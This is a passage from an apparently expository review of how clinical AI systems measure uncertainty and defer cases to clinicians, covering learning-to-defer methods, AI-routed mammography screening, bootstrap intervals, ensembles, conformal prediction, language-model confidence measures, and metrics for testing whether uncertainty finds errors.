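They tested this on health insurance data by predicting whether a patient had other serious illnesses. A second neural network simulated the doctor. Unlike the model, it had access to the patient's main condition, and it made errors in 16% of cases, compared with the model's 21%. In one experiment they made this simulated doctor unreliable for men by flipping 30% of its answers about them, which left it less accurate overall than the model. The system that had learned to defer then sent it relatively more women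 and fewer men than a system trained with a fixed penalty for each rejection. A simpler version, with two cut-offs on the model's score, couldn't make this adjustment because the score was its only information about the patient.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out how to train such a system in one step. They showed that when all errors cost the same and reviews are free, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right about this case as the model is. (A review cost adds a margin, like the 4 points in the example above.) Their method gives a classifier one extra output, "defer", alongside the possible diagnoses. For each training case the loss is

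−log(score for the true diagnosis) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log(score for "defer")

where the scores for all the outputs add up to 1. When the expert got a case right, training raises the score for "defer" as well as the score for the true diagnosis. When the expert got it wrong, only the diagnosis counts, so the model has to learn that case itself. With enough data, each output settles at the corresponding probability divided by 1 plus the expert's chance of being right. If the likeliest diagnosis has a probability of 85% and the expert would be right 95% of the time, the scores are 0.85/1.95 ≈ 0.44 and 0.95/1.95 ≈ 0.49. "Defer" has the higher score, so the case goes to the expert.

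A more obvious method is to train one model to make the diagnosis and another to predict when the expert will be right, then compare them. Given unlimited data and flexible models, this leads to the same deferral rule. Mozannar and Sontag found that training both together helps when data or model capacity is limited, because the classifier doesn't need to be accurate on cases the expert handles well. In 200 simulated datasets with simple linear models, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than separate training (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1). On a standard set of small photographs, joint training scored 70.1% and separate training 62.3% with 2,000 training images, but the average advantage with the full training set was only about one point. The two methods did about equally well at classifying offensive tweets.

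The tweet experiment also showed that deferral can make a combined system less fair than the classifier or the expert alone. The gap in false positive rates between tweets in African-American English and other tweets was 0.03 for one simulated expert and 0.23 for the classifier. When the classifier deferred to that expert by comparing confidence scores, the gap was 0.45. Researchers therefore can't infer from separate tests of the model and the clinicians how a deferral system treats subgroups of patients.

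These results are a weak guide to how much learning to defer would help in a hospital. The experts in both papers were mostly simulated, including those for Mozannar and Sontag's chest X-rays, and a simulated expert doesn't get tired or change its behaviour when it sees only difficult cases. How real clinicians respond to abstention is covered under testing the signal in use. The methods also need both clinicians' answers and the correct answers for many training cases, and few medical datasets include both. Later researchers have extended the approach to choosing between several experts, as *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work on missing expert labels and on controlling each expert's workload. All of these methods treat a case as a single decision. Deciding when to hand over during a course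 of treatment is a harder problem, covered under decisions made in sequence.

### Triggers from outside the system

Even if everything so far is true, a clinical AI system may not need to express uncertainty. The clinic needs to know which cases to review, but it could get that information from another source. I think this is the best objection to the argument, and it is largely right.

 The trigger can come from a second model, from a check on the inputs, or from a fixed limit on the system's tasks.

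A clinic with a second model can review the cases on which the two models disagree. Suppose both models give yes-or-no answers for the same 1,000 patients and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 180 patients, including about 90 of the 100 the first model got wrong. That is better than the signal in the original example, and neither model has to report its confidence. But models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If the two share 60 of their errors, they disagree on only 80 patients, and those 60 wrong answers go unreviewed because both models agree on them.

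Zhang and Fu (2026), in *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, propose, but don't test, disagreement between language models as one possible trigger for deferring to a clinician in Quicker, a system that drafts clinical guidelines. They also warn that deferring too readily can delay care by withholding well-supported recommendations, and suggest counting those cases as well as the overconfident ones.

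A check for unfamiliar inputs compares the patient with the training data without using the model's answer. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe one that withholds predictions for patients younger than any the model was trained on. A very simple version would catch the woman in the sleep apnoea example because of her unusually thin neck, without any change to BASH-GN. However, it would miss typical patients whose risk is close to the cut-off, where a model can be wrong almost half the time even with plenty of data.

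A fixed limit, such as a written rule that sends every patient with a previous operation to a clinician, requires no confidence score. If 200 of the 1,000 patients have had a previous operation and the model gets 30% of them wrong, the rule catches the same 60 errors as the confidence score did. However, developers have to break down the model's errors by patient group in a validation study to learn about the 30%. The rule also can't separate the easy cases from the hard ones within the group.

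When clinicians can't review every case, handing over selected cases works better than random review only if someone knows beforehand where the clinician is likely to do better than the system. The system's confidence score is one source of that information, though sometimes a poor one. Researchers who rely on another source should report the rule that triggers a hand-over, the share of cases it sends to clinicians and the share of errors it finds, as they would for a confidence score.

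### Risk scores in breast screening

In a large randomised trial of breast screening, an AI score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on 105,934 Swedish women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, one radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. These radiologists also saw the AI's findings as they read.

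The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 narrowly does so. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 expert position paper.

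This is good evidence that a score can direct radiologists' effort without an obvious loss of safety. But the score measures the risk of cancer, so the trial is not evidence about uncertainty signals. The researchers chose a score of 10 for double reading because cancer becomes much more common there, not because the AI was less reliable. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the routing, since the AI also helped radiologists find cancers. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, which is a fixed limit of the kind described above.

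The difference between risk and uncertainty is clearest when the risk is high. If a mammogram shows an obvious tumour and the calibrated probability of cancer is 95%, the risk is very high, but an AI that recommends recalling the woman has only a 5% chance of being wrong. For a yes-or-no answer that follows the likelier outcome, the chance of error is greatest at a probability of 50% and falls towards 0% and 100%, while the risk score rises across the whole range. A low risk score doesn't guarantee that the AI is right, because an image unlike anything in the training data can also receive a low score.

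Risk can still be a useful trigger, because cancer is rare in screening. If 5% of women with a score of 10 had cancer and 0.1% of the others did, a verdict of "normal" would be wrong 50 times as often in the top group, so a second reader would have far more missed cancers to find there. But the score can't identify the cancers missed among women with low scores. In the 2023 study *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, 74 of 305 interval cancers (24.3%) had AI scores between 1 and 5. Some of those tumours may not have been visible at screening, so they may not all be AI errors.

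Developers can turn a risk score into a rough confidence signal by using two thresholds. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) did this with German screening data, treating very low and very high scores as confident answers and referring the cases in between to a radiologist. The table gives their results at two screening sites that supplied no training data.

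| Who decides | Cancers detected | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise the radiologist | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The algorithm did worse than a radiologist when it decided every case, but when it handed over the cases it was unsure about, the two together did better than the radiologist alone. It also cleared 63% of the mammograms as normal. These results come from a simulation on past cases, funded by the company that developed the AI, which assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer. The simulation counted only cancers that screening had found, so it can't show what would happen to interval cancers.

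A Dutch team led by Verboom gave an AI separate outputs for risk and uncertainty, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The team used half of 41,469 past mammograms to set the thresholds and the other half to test them. In the simulation, the AI decided alone on the 38% of mammograms where its uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read the rest. This system found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, against 6.7 when two radiologists read every mammogram, and recalled almost the same number of women.

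The AI's AUROC was 0.96 on the mammograms it read with low uncertainty and 0.87 on the others, yet cancer was about equally common in both groups, at 9.8 and 8.6 per 1,000. Sorting by risk score would have put most of the cancers in one group, whereas sorting by uncertainty separated reliable answers from unreliable ones, though not perfectly. The AI gave a low risk score with low uncertainty to one woman whose early cancer the radiologists had found, so in the simulation no radiologist would have seen her mammogram.

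## Choosing a measure for a single prediction

Which uncertainty measure to use depends mainly on what the system outputs and how much access researchers have to the model. Developers can refit a small risk model hundreds of times, but users of a commercial language model may see only the text it returns. The measures also describe different things. An interval around a predicted risk of 31% shows how much that estimate might change if the model had been trained on different patients, while a conformal set lists the diagnoses that are still plausible. A separate section covers testing whether a measure finds the system's errors.

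### Calibrated probabilities

The measure that requires the least computation for a risk model is the probability it already produces. If the model is calibrated, this probability gives the chance of error directly. An answer of "no apnoea" at a risk of 31% will be wrong for about 31 in 100 such patients.

To check calibration, researchers need a set of patients with known outcomes, preferably from the hospital that will use the model. They plot the observed rate of disease against the predicted risk and draw a curve with a confidence interval. In the breast cancer example from Riley and colleagues, women with a predicted recurrence risk of 80% had an actual recurrence rate that was probably between 78% and 100%. Researchers can calculate this interval for somebody else's model because they don't need the training data. But the interval describes the whole group of patients with an estimate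 of 80%, whatever their age or type of tumour.

As with the forecast of rain, the probability alone doesn't show how much evidence is behind it.

### Intervals from refitted models

Bootstrapping measures how much a patient's estimated risk depends on which patients happened to be in the training data. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend the following procedure:

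1. Draw a new sample from the training patients, of the same size and with replacement. Some patients will appear several times and about 37% not at all.
2. Repeat the whole model-building process on this sample, including any selection of predictors and tuning.
3. Use the new model to estimate the risk of every original patient.
4. Do this at least 200 times.

The middle 95% of a patient's estimates is the interval. With 200 refits, that means dropping the five lowest and the five highest.

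Developers are most likely to skip part of step 2. If they started with 30 candidate predictors, kept six and refit only those six, the interval leaves out the uncertainty about which predictors to keep. *MRI-based radiomics prediction of somatostatin receptor ligand response in acromegaly* shows how large this uncertainty can be. Its model, developed on only 49 patients, uses three features of brain scans to predict how patients with a hormone disorder respond to a drug. In 1,000 refits, the process selected the first feature 50.5% of the time, the second 27.0% and the third 15.5%.

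Two summary figures are useful alongside the interval. Suppose the original model gives a woman a risk of 31% and five refits give 17, 24, 33, 38 and 45% (a real analysis would have 200 or more). The mean absolute prediction error is the average distance from the original estimate, here (14 + 7 + 2 + 7 + 14) / 5 = 8.8 percentage points. The classification instability index is the share of refits that put her on the other side of the decision threshold. At a treatment threshold of 20%, one of the five refits does so, so her index is 20%. In the acromegaly study, the index averaged 26.3%, and for six of the 49 patients, most refits gave a different classification from the published model.

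A single prediction can vary much more across refits when the training set is small. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, predicted death within 30 days of a heart attack. In models trained on 40,830 patients, an original estimate of 20% varied between about 15% and 25% across refits. In models trained on a random 500 of those patients, it varied between about 0% and 80%. The AUROC reflected little of this instability, since 95% of the refits from the small sample scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

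Meeting a minimum sample size does not guarantee stable predictions for individuals either. Riley and Collins used 752 patients from the same dataset, enough by their own published criteria for a model with seven predictors, but patients with an estimate of 40% still had a 95% range of about 20% to 60%. Model settings also affect stability. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had a mean absolute prediction error of 4.7 points with the software's default settings and 1.9 points when they limited the depth of the trees. When they then held back 300 of the 752 patients to recalibrate the forest, the error rose to 4.5 points. In a small study, correcting calibration with a held-out set can therefore reduce stability more than the developers expect. Riley and colleagues suggest resampling as an alternative.

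Refitting can also change the best estimate. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. The fitted equation gives 5.1%, but the average across the refitted models is 4.7%, which is below his threshold. The average is the better figure to act on because it accounts for the uncertainty in the equation. The two figures will usually lead to the same decision unless the risk is close to the threshold.

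For an ordinary logistic regression, developers can take a shortcut. The fitting software produces a variance-covariance matrix, a table that shows how uncertain the coefficients are and how their errors are related. Developers can use it to calculate a standard error for each patient's sum, before the logistic function turns the sum into a probability. In the sleep apnoea example the sum was −0.79. If its standard error were 0.3, the 95% interval would be −0.79 ± 1.96 × 0.3, or −1.38 to −0.20, which corresponds to risks of 20% to 45%. The shortcut ignores the selection of predictors, so its intervals tend to be too narrow when developers used the data to choose the predictors.

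Refitting takes little compute for a regression but a lot for a large neural network, and it has to happen before publication. Hospitals can't calculate the interval for a new patient from the equation alone; they need the refitted models, the variance-covariance matrix, or the original data and code.

A narrow bootstrap interval shows only that a new sample from the same population would give a similar answer. A model that gave everybody the average risk would have very narrow intervals but be useless. Bootstrap intervals also leave out the differences between hospitals and modelling methods that Barreñada and colleagues measured. When those differences were included, the 95% range of one woman's risk estimates spanned 99 percentage points, even with 10,000 training patients.

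### Entropy, ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A neural network that classifies scans first produces a raw score for each diagnosis. The softmax function turns these scores into numbers that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, say that these outputs already are an uncertainty measure, though often an overconfident one. They call it a misconception, held by some researchers, that an ordinary network can't express uncertainty at all. They reviewed 53 papers on signals such as heart and brain recordings, and recommend that anyone who proposes a measure that needs more computation compare it with the ordinary network.

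Temperature scaling corrects for overconfidence by dividing every raw score by the same constant before applying softmax. If two diagnoses have raw scores of 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 88%, which falls to 73% with a constant of 2. Developers choose the constant that best fits a set of labelled cases. In a yes-or-no task, temperature scaling doesn't change how cases rank by uncertainty. It can therefore help a clinic that defers every case with an estimated chance of error above 9%, but not one that reviews the 200 least certain cases.

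Predictive entropy summarises all the probabilities in one number:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

The sum runs over the possible diagnoses. For two diagnoses, H is 0 bits when the network gives one of them 100% and 1 bit when it gives each 50%. Entropy then ranks patients in the same order as the higher probability does, so it adds nothing to the ranking. With three or more diagnoses, the rankings can differ. Probabilities of 60, 40 and 0% give 0.97 bits, and 60, 20 and 20% give 1.37 bits. If the probabilities are right, the top diagnosis has a 40% chance of being wrong in both cases. A clinic that wants to send likely errors to a doctor should therefore use the top probability, while entropy is more useful for judging how much uncertainty remains about the diagnosis.

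A single network's probabilities leave out most of the uncertainty about the network itself. Developers can estimate some of it with a deep ensemble, which consists of several networks with the same design, each trained from a different random starting point. They average the networks' probabilities and use the disagreement between them as an additional measure of uncertainty. Five to ten networks are usually enough, but training them takes five to ten times as much computation as training one. Unlike bootstrap refits, the networks are normally trained on the same patients, so they can all make the same mistakes. A standard logistic regression reaches the same equation from any starting point, so developers need bootstrap samples to estimate its uncertainty.

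Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, because it measures disagreement between runs of the same network with different parts randomly switched off. It requires no extra training if the developers already used dropout in training, which explains much of its appeal. But each prediction takes many runs. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* found that the estimates settled after 50 to 100 runs, but they were not well calibrated. The average gap between stated and observed probabilities was 7.6 percentage points, the largest of six set-ups, compared with 2.4 points for a support vector machine, an older and simpler classifier.

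The amount of disagreement also depends on how much of the network the developers switch off. In *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues (2026) tried rates from 10% to 50% in models that predict outcomes of radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. They kept the rate with the highest AUROC, which was 20% for side effects and 10% for tumour control and survival. This is a sensible way to choose an accurate model, but it doesn't ensure that the predictions have the right spread.

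MacRae and colleagues also tested test-time augmentation, which changes the input instead of the network. It runs the same case many times with small alterations, such as rotating or flipping the scan. For difficulty swallowing, it reduced the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.80. The researchers suspect that the alterations were unrealistic for models that combine scans with radiation doses and clinical facts. Random noise added to a scan resembles the noise from a real scanner, but it is less realistic in a radiation plan and meaningless in a patient's smoking history.

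### Splitting the total into two parts

With several predictions for the same patient, researchers can divide the total entropy into an aleatoric and an epistemic part:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy estimates the aleatoric part, because it is the uncertainty that remains within each network. Mutual information measures how much the networks disagree, and researchers use it to estimate the epistemic part.

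Suppose the two networks in an ensemble give the woman with suspected sleep apnoea risks of 5% and 57%, as in the earlier variance example. The average risk is 31%, which has an entropy of 0.893 bits. The entropies of the two separate predictions are 0.286 and 0.986 bits, which average 0.636. The mutual information is 0.893 − 0.636 = 0.257 bits, so about 29% of the total uncertainty is epistemic.

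The arithmetic is exact, but the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are only rough. De Jong and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work in which the two estimates rise and fall together. They conclude that current methods can't support different actions for different kinds of uncertainty in classification. This is a serious problem for proposals such as the CURE-AI framework described earlier.

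More training patients should reduce epistemic uncertainty, so MacRae and colleagues retrained their models on steadily larger groups and repeated the process ten times. Mutual information and variance fell only for the ensemble, and only for one of the four outcomes, dry mouth. They also found mutual information erratic for yes-or-no outcomes. It is often a small difference between two much larger numbers, such as 0.893 and 0.890, so a small random error in either can exceed the difference itself. For yes-or-no predictions, it is safer to report the average probability and the variance between the networks, and to describe the variance as disagreement.

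### Distance from the training patients

Another option is to measure how far a patient is from the patients the model learned from. van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology*, did this for a model that sorts tumours of the thymus, a gland in the chest, into low and high risk. It uses two features of a CT scan and had 100 training patients. For a given label, the score is

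D × (D / a)

where D is the distance to the training patients with that label and a is the distance to the nearest patient without it. Lower scores mean less uncertainty. The measure needs no retraining and is easy to explain to a radiologist.

The score can also fail badly. A patient in the middle of the training data might be 0.10 from the high-risk cases and 0.12 from the low-risk ones, giving a score for "high risk" of 0.10 × 0.10 / 0.12 ≈ 0.08. A second patient, unlike anyone in the training data, might be 0.3 from the high-risk cases and 1.5 from the low-risk ones, giving a score of 0.06. The formula ranks the second patient's prediction as safer because being much closer to one group than the other makes up for being far from both. Van Daalen and colleagues report a similar failure, in which the score rated an outlier as acceptable. Reporting D separately alongside the score would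 expose such cases.

### Conformal prediction

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common way to build the sets of answers used in conformal prediction. The method works with any trained model and a set of labelled cases that were not used to train the model.

Suppose a model sorts skin lesions into moles, melanomas and keratoses (harmless growths), and the developers have 99 calibration cases. For each one they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. If it gave 80% to the right answer, the score is 0.2. High scores mean bad predictions. The developers want the set to miss the correct diagnosis at most 10% of the time, so they sort the scores and take the one at position

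(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90

The cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.72, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.72 = 28%.

| Patient | Mole | Melanoma | Keratosis | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 7% | 3% | Mole |
| B | 55% | 35% | 10% | Mole, melanoma |
| C | 36% | 33% | 31% | All three |

The guarantee comes from ranking the new patient's score, which is still unknown, together with the 99 others. If the new patient comes from the same population, that score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct diagnosis. This holds however good or bad the model is, but a poor model keeps its coverage by producing large sets. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found a similar pattern.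 Its sets for abnormal cervical cells reliably contained the true class but often included classes that experts considered unlikely.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the same uncertainty can produce a prediction set with both answers or with neither. If a patient's risk is 45%, "yes" (45%) and "no" (55%) both meet a cut-off of 40%. If the model is generally more accurate and the cut-off is 70%, neither does, and the set is empty. *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*, on multiple sclerosis, describes outputs with one label, several or none. A clinical tool should display an empty set as "no reliable answer", because a clinician could easily read a blank as "no disease".

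#### Why the guarantee is an average

The counting argument applies to a patient drawn at random from the population, not to a patient with particular features. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have a common type of skin and 100 have a rare one. If the sets contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of the first group and 45% of the second, they cover 855 + 45 = 900 patients. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, but the sets miss the correct diagnosis for 55 of the 100 patients in the second group. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give an example in which average coverage is 95% but coverage for everyone under 25 is zero.

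Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for each patient's exact feature values and still give useful intervals. Features such as age and blood pressure vary continuously, so no calibration patient matches the new one exactly, and the data can't rule out that patients with exactly these values behave differently. Even guaranteeing 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of patients makes the intervals too wide. All the misses could fall in a single such group, so to keep them below 5% of that group they must stay below 0.5% of all patients. That means using 99.5% intervals instead of 95% ones, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better. Researchers are still studying weaker guarantees, including in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025).

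Developers can provide a guarantee for a few groups chosen in advance by calculating a separate cut-off for each group. They can also calculate one for each diagnosis, which matters when a dangerous disease is rare. With one cut-off for all diagnoses, if only five of the 99 calibration cases were melanomas, the sets could miss all five and still cover 95% of cases. But a separate cut-off for melanoma at a 10% error target requires at least nine melanomas. With only eight, the cut-off would be the ninth smallest score, which does not exist, so the method would have to include melanoma in every set.

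The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error target, the long-run coverage of one particular tool will usually be between 83% and 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 cases, which narrows the range to between 88% and 92%. Neither the guarantee nor these ranges hold if the tool is used at a hospital with different patients.

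#### Intervals for numbers

Conformal prediction can also give an interval for a numerical result, such as blood pressure or a symptom score. This prediction interval is meant to contain the patient's actual result, so it accounts for chance variation as well as uncertainty about the model. It is usually much wider than a confidence interval for the average result of similar patients.

The simplest score is the distance between the predicted and the actual value. *Auditing Construct Overlap in Explainable Machine Learning* (2026) used it in a study of burnout and depression among students. The cut-off was 17.7 points on a 100-point scale, so every student got an interval of the prediction plus or minus 17.7, or 35.4 points wide. The paper concludes that the model can't guide decisions about individuals, and that any other method would give comparable intervals. The first conclusion looks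 right. The standard deviation of the outcome was 14.7 points, so if the outcomes were roughly bell-shaped, a 90% interval that ignored the model would be about 48 points wide. The second conclusion is less certain, because this score gives everyone the same width by design. Dividing each error by its expected size could give narrower intervals to the more predictable students and wider ones to the rest.

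### Measures for language models

Uncertainty is harder to measure in language models because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Researchers mostly use the model's stated confidence, token probabilities or agreement between repeated answers.

To get a stated confidence, the user asks the model how sure it is, for example as a percentage. This takes almost no extra work and can be done with any model. But the model generates the percentage as text, like the rest of its answer, so nothing ensures that answers marked "90%" are right nine times out of ten. Rephrasing the request can also change the number. The request needs to specify what the percentage refers to, because "Pneumonia, 80%" might mean the patient's risk of pneumonia or the chance that the whole answer is correct. Researchers should treat stated confidence as a raw score and compare it with the share of correct answers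 on labelled cases before anybody relies on it.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact text. If "pulmonary" has a probability of 60% and "embolism" then has 95%, the answer "pulmonary embolism" has 57%. This can understate the model's confidence in the diagnosis, because some of the remaining probability goes to other names for it, such as "PE" and "blood clot in the lung". Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities because they have more tokens. Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems, since researchers can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, but clinical cases don't come with a fixed list of answers.

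Token probabilities are also harder to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning first, because the probability of the final answer depends on that reasoning. After three paragraphs of reasoning that support a pulmonary embolism, the model may give that answer 99%, even if its reasoning in another run would have supported pneumonia. Some providers also don't release token probabilities.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how much its answers vary. Suppose it answers ten times, with "pulmonary embolism" six times, "PE" once, "blood clot in the lung" once and "pneumonia" twice. Counting exact wordings gives four different answers and an entropy of 1.57 bits. The first three wordings mean the same thing, so grouping by meaning leaves two answers, with shares of 80% and 20%, and an entropy of 0.72 bits. Researchers call the entropy of the grouped answers semantic entropy.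 They often form the groups by having a second language model judge whether two answers imply each other.

Measuring agreement in meaning needs only the text of the answers, so it works with closed commercial models. It multiplies the computation by the number of repeats, and comparing the answers adds more. A careless comparison could group "give 5 mg" with "give 50 mg" because they look almost identical, an error that matters in medicine. A long answer may contain one doubtful claim among ten reliable ones, so researchers have to split it into separate claims first. They also have to allow some randomness in the repeats, because a model set to pick the most likely token every time will give nearly the same answer whether or not it is right. Even with randomness, a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it every time.

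Any of these measures can serve as the score in conformal prediction. For questions with a fixed list of answers, for instance, researchers could use 1 minus the share of repeats that gave the correct answer. The resulting prediction sets would have the usual guarantee of average coverage if the calibration questions resemble the ones clinicians ask.

### What studies have used so far

Monte Carlo dropout was the most common method in two recent reviews. *Artificial intelligence uncertainty quantification in radiotherapy applications* (Wahid, Kaffey and colleagues, 2024) covers 56 papers. Dropout made up 32% of the reported methods, followed by ensembles at 16%, and conformal prediction was among the rarer ones. In the review by de Jong and colleagues, 20 of the 53 papers used dropout and eight used ensembles. Only three recalibrated the probabilities afterwards.

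These counts describe research up to about the end of 2023, before most clinical work on language models. Half of the radiotherapy papers dealt with outlining tumours and organs, which is a different task from predicting a patient's outcome. Popularity is also weak evidence of quality, since dropout is the easiest method to add to an existing network. De Jong and colleagues recommend ensembles with recalibration for classification, and know of no method that consistently does better.

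Many papers don't report enough detail for others to repeat the measurement. Wahid and colleagues found that 77% didn't state whether they were studying aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. That distinction is unreliable, so reporting the formula matters more than reporting the type of uncertainty. From "We used Monte Carlo dropout", readers can learn how the researchers produced a set of predictions, but not whether they then calculated an entropy, a variance or something else. Among the metrics in the radiotherapy papers, 34% were based on variance, 27% on entropy and 16% on probability, and the researchers had defined the other 23% themselves.

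A study can combine measures, for example a calibrated probability with a bootstrap interval, as long as it states which one triggers a review. The table lists what each measure requires.

| Measure | Suitable output | Data needed | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probability | Risk or diagnosis | Labelled cases from the setting of use | Output only |
| Bootstrap interval | Risk | Original training data | Full model-building code, at least 200 refits |
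| Variance-covariance interval | Risk from a regression | None beyond the original fit | Coefficients and their matrix |
| Deep ensemble | Diagnosis, risk or number from a neural network | Original training data | Training code, usually 5 to 10 training runs |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Diagnosis, risk or number from a neural network | None beyond the original training | The network itself, 50 to 100 runs per case |
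| Distance from training patients | Any, if the features are known | Features of the training patients | None |
| Conformal prediction | Diagnosis or number | Labelled cases from the setting of use, ideally about 1,000 | Output only, with a score for each possible answer |
| Stated confidence | Text | Labelled cases to check it | Output only |
| Token probabilities | Short text or multiple choice | Labelled cases to check them | Token probabilities from the provider |
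| Agreement in meaning | Text | Labelled cases to check it | Output only, about 10 runs per question |

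## Testing whether the measure finds the errors

An uncertainty measure helps with deferral only if the system is wrong more often on the cases it marks as uncertain. Researchers can check this on stored cases with known answers before any clinician uses the system. They mostly use four tests: calibration error, the area under the curve for detecting errors, the curve of error rate against the share of cases the system answers, and coverage. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

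### Calibration and ranking

Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients and always reports 90% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated but useless for deferral, because every patient has the same score. A clinic with time to review 200 patients would have to pick them at random.

The table compares this model (A) with two others. Each gets 100 of 1,000 patients wrong. Models B and C both give lower confidence to a group of 200 patients that contains 60 of the errors, but they report different confidence percentages for that group.

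| Model | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC for errors | Error rate when it answers 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for everyone | 0 | 0.50 | 10% |
| B | 70% for 200 patients, 95% for 800 | 0 | 0.72 | 5% |
| C | 98% for 200 patients, 99% for 800 | 0.088 | 0.72 | 5% |

To get the calibration error, researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten of them. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and then they average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. For model C this gives

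0.2 × |0.70 − 0.98| + 0.8 × |0.95 − 0.99| = 0.088

or 8.8 percentage points. A large value is bad, but it doesn't show the direction of the problem. A model that is 80% sure and right 90% of the time has an error of 0.10, and so does one that is 100% sure and right 90% of the time. Small samples also inflate the figure. On 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy would typically show an error of about 0.02 to 0.05, depending on how many bins its answers fall into.

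The AUROC for detecting errors is the chance that a random wrong answer has lower confidence than a random right one, with ties counting as half. For models B and C, the wrong answer has lower confidence in 50.7% of pairs and the two tie in 43.1%, so the AUROC is 0.507 + 0.431/2 ≈ 0.72. A value near 0.5 means confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, and a value below 0.5 means confidence tends to be higher when the model is wrong. Most papers use AUROC to mean how well a model separates ill patients from healthy ones, so readers need to check which AUROC a paper reports.

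Models B and C would work equally well for a clinic with 200 review slots. But under the 9% threshold from the earlier example, model C would never defer, because its estimated chance of error is 1% or 2% for everyone.

### Error rate against answered share

The AUROC for errors doesn't depend on how many errors a model makes. If a model is wrong about 500 of 1,000 patients and its uncertainty scores rank all 500 above the rest, reviewing the 200 most uncertain patients still leaves 300 errors among the other 800, a rate of 37.5%. Model A's rate is only 10%, even though its scores can't rank its errors at all.

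Researchers can rank the cases by confidence, remove the least certain ones step by step, and plot the error rate among those that remain against the share of cases the model still answers. The curve reflects both the model's accuracy and how well the measure ranks the cases. The error rate should fall as the model answers fewer cases. If it stays flat, the measure is no better than random selection, and if it rises, the measure is removing the model's better answers. Some papers report only the area under the curve, which averages over shares that no clinic would choose, such as answering 5% of patients. The error rate at the share the clinic plans to use is more informative.

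When a disease is rare, the curve can look good even if the model misses every ill patient it answers for. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients have the disease, and Model B gives 200 patients a risk of 30% and the other 800 a risk of 5%. These risks are accurate, so 60 of the 200 and 40 of the 800 are ill. No risk reaches 50%, so the model answers "no disease" for everyone and is wrong about all 100 ill patients. Deferring the 200 halves the error rate, but the model still misses all 40 ill patients in the answered group. Studies should therefore also report the share of ill patients in the answered group that the model misses.

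### Coverage

Researchers compare coverage, the share of sets or intervals that contain the truth, with its target. If coverage is 80% and the target is 90%, the sets leave out the right answer twice as often as intended. High coverage can also be a bad result, because a set that lists every diagnosis has 100% coverage. Studies also need to report the average set size and the coverage in each important group of patients.

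### Intensive-care records and chest X-rays

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested models that predict which of 25 conditions an intensive care patient has. The main model, MedFuse, combines health records with chest X-rays. Its average AUROC across the conditions was 0.739, compared with 0.681 for a model that used only the records.

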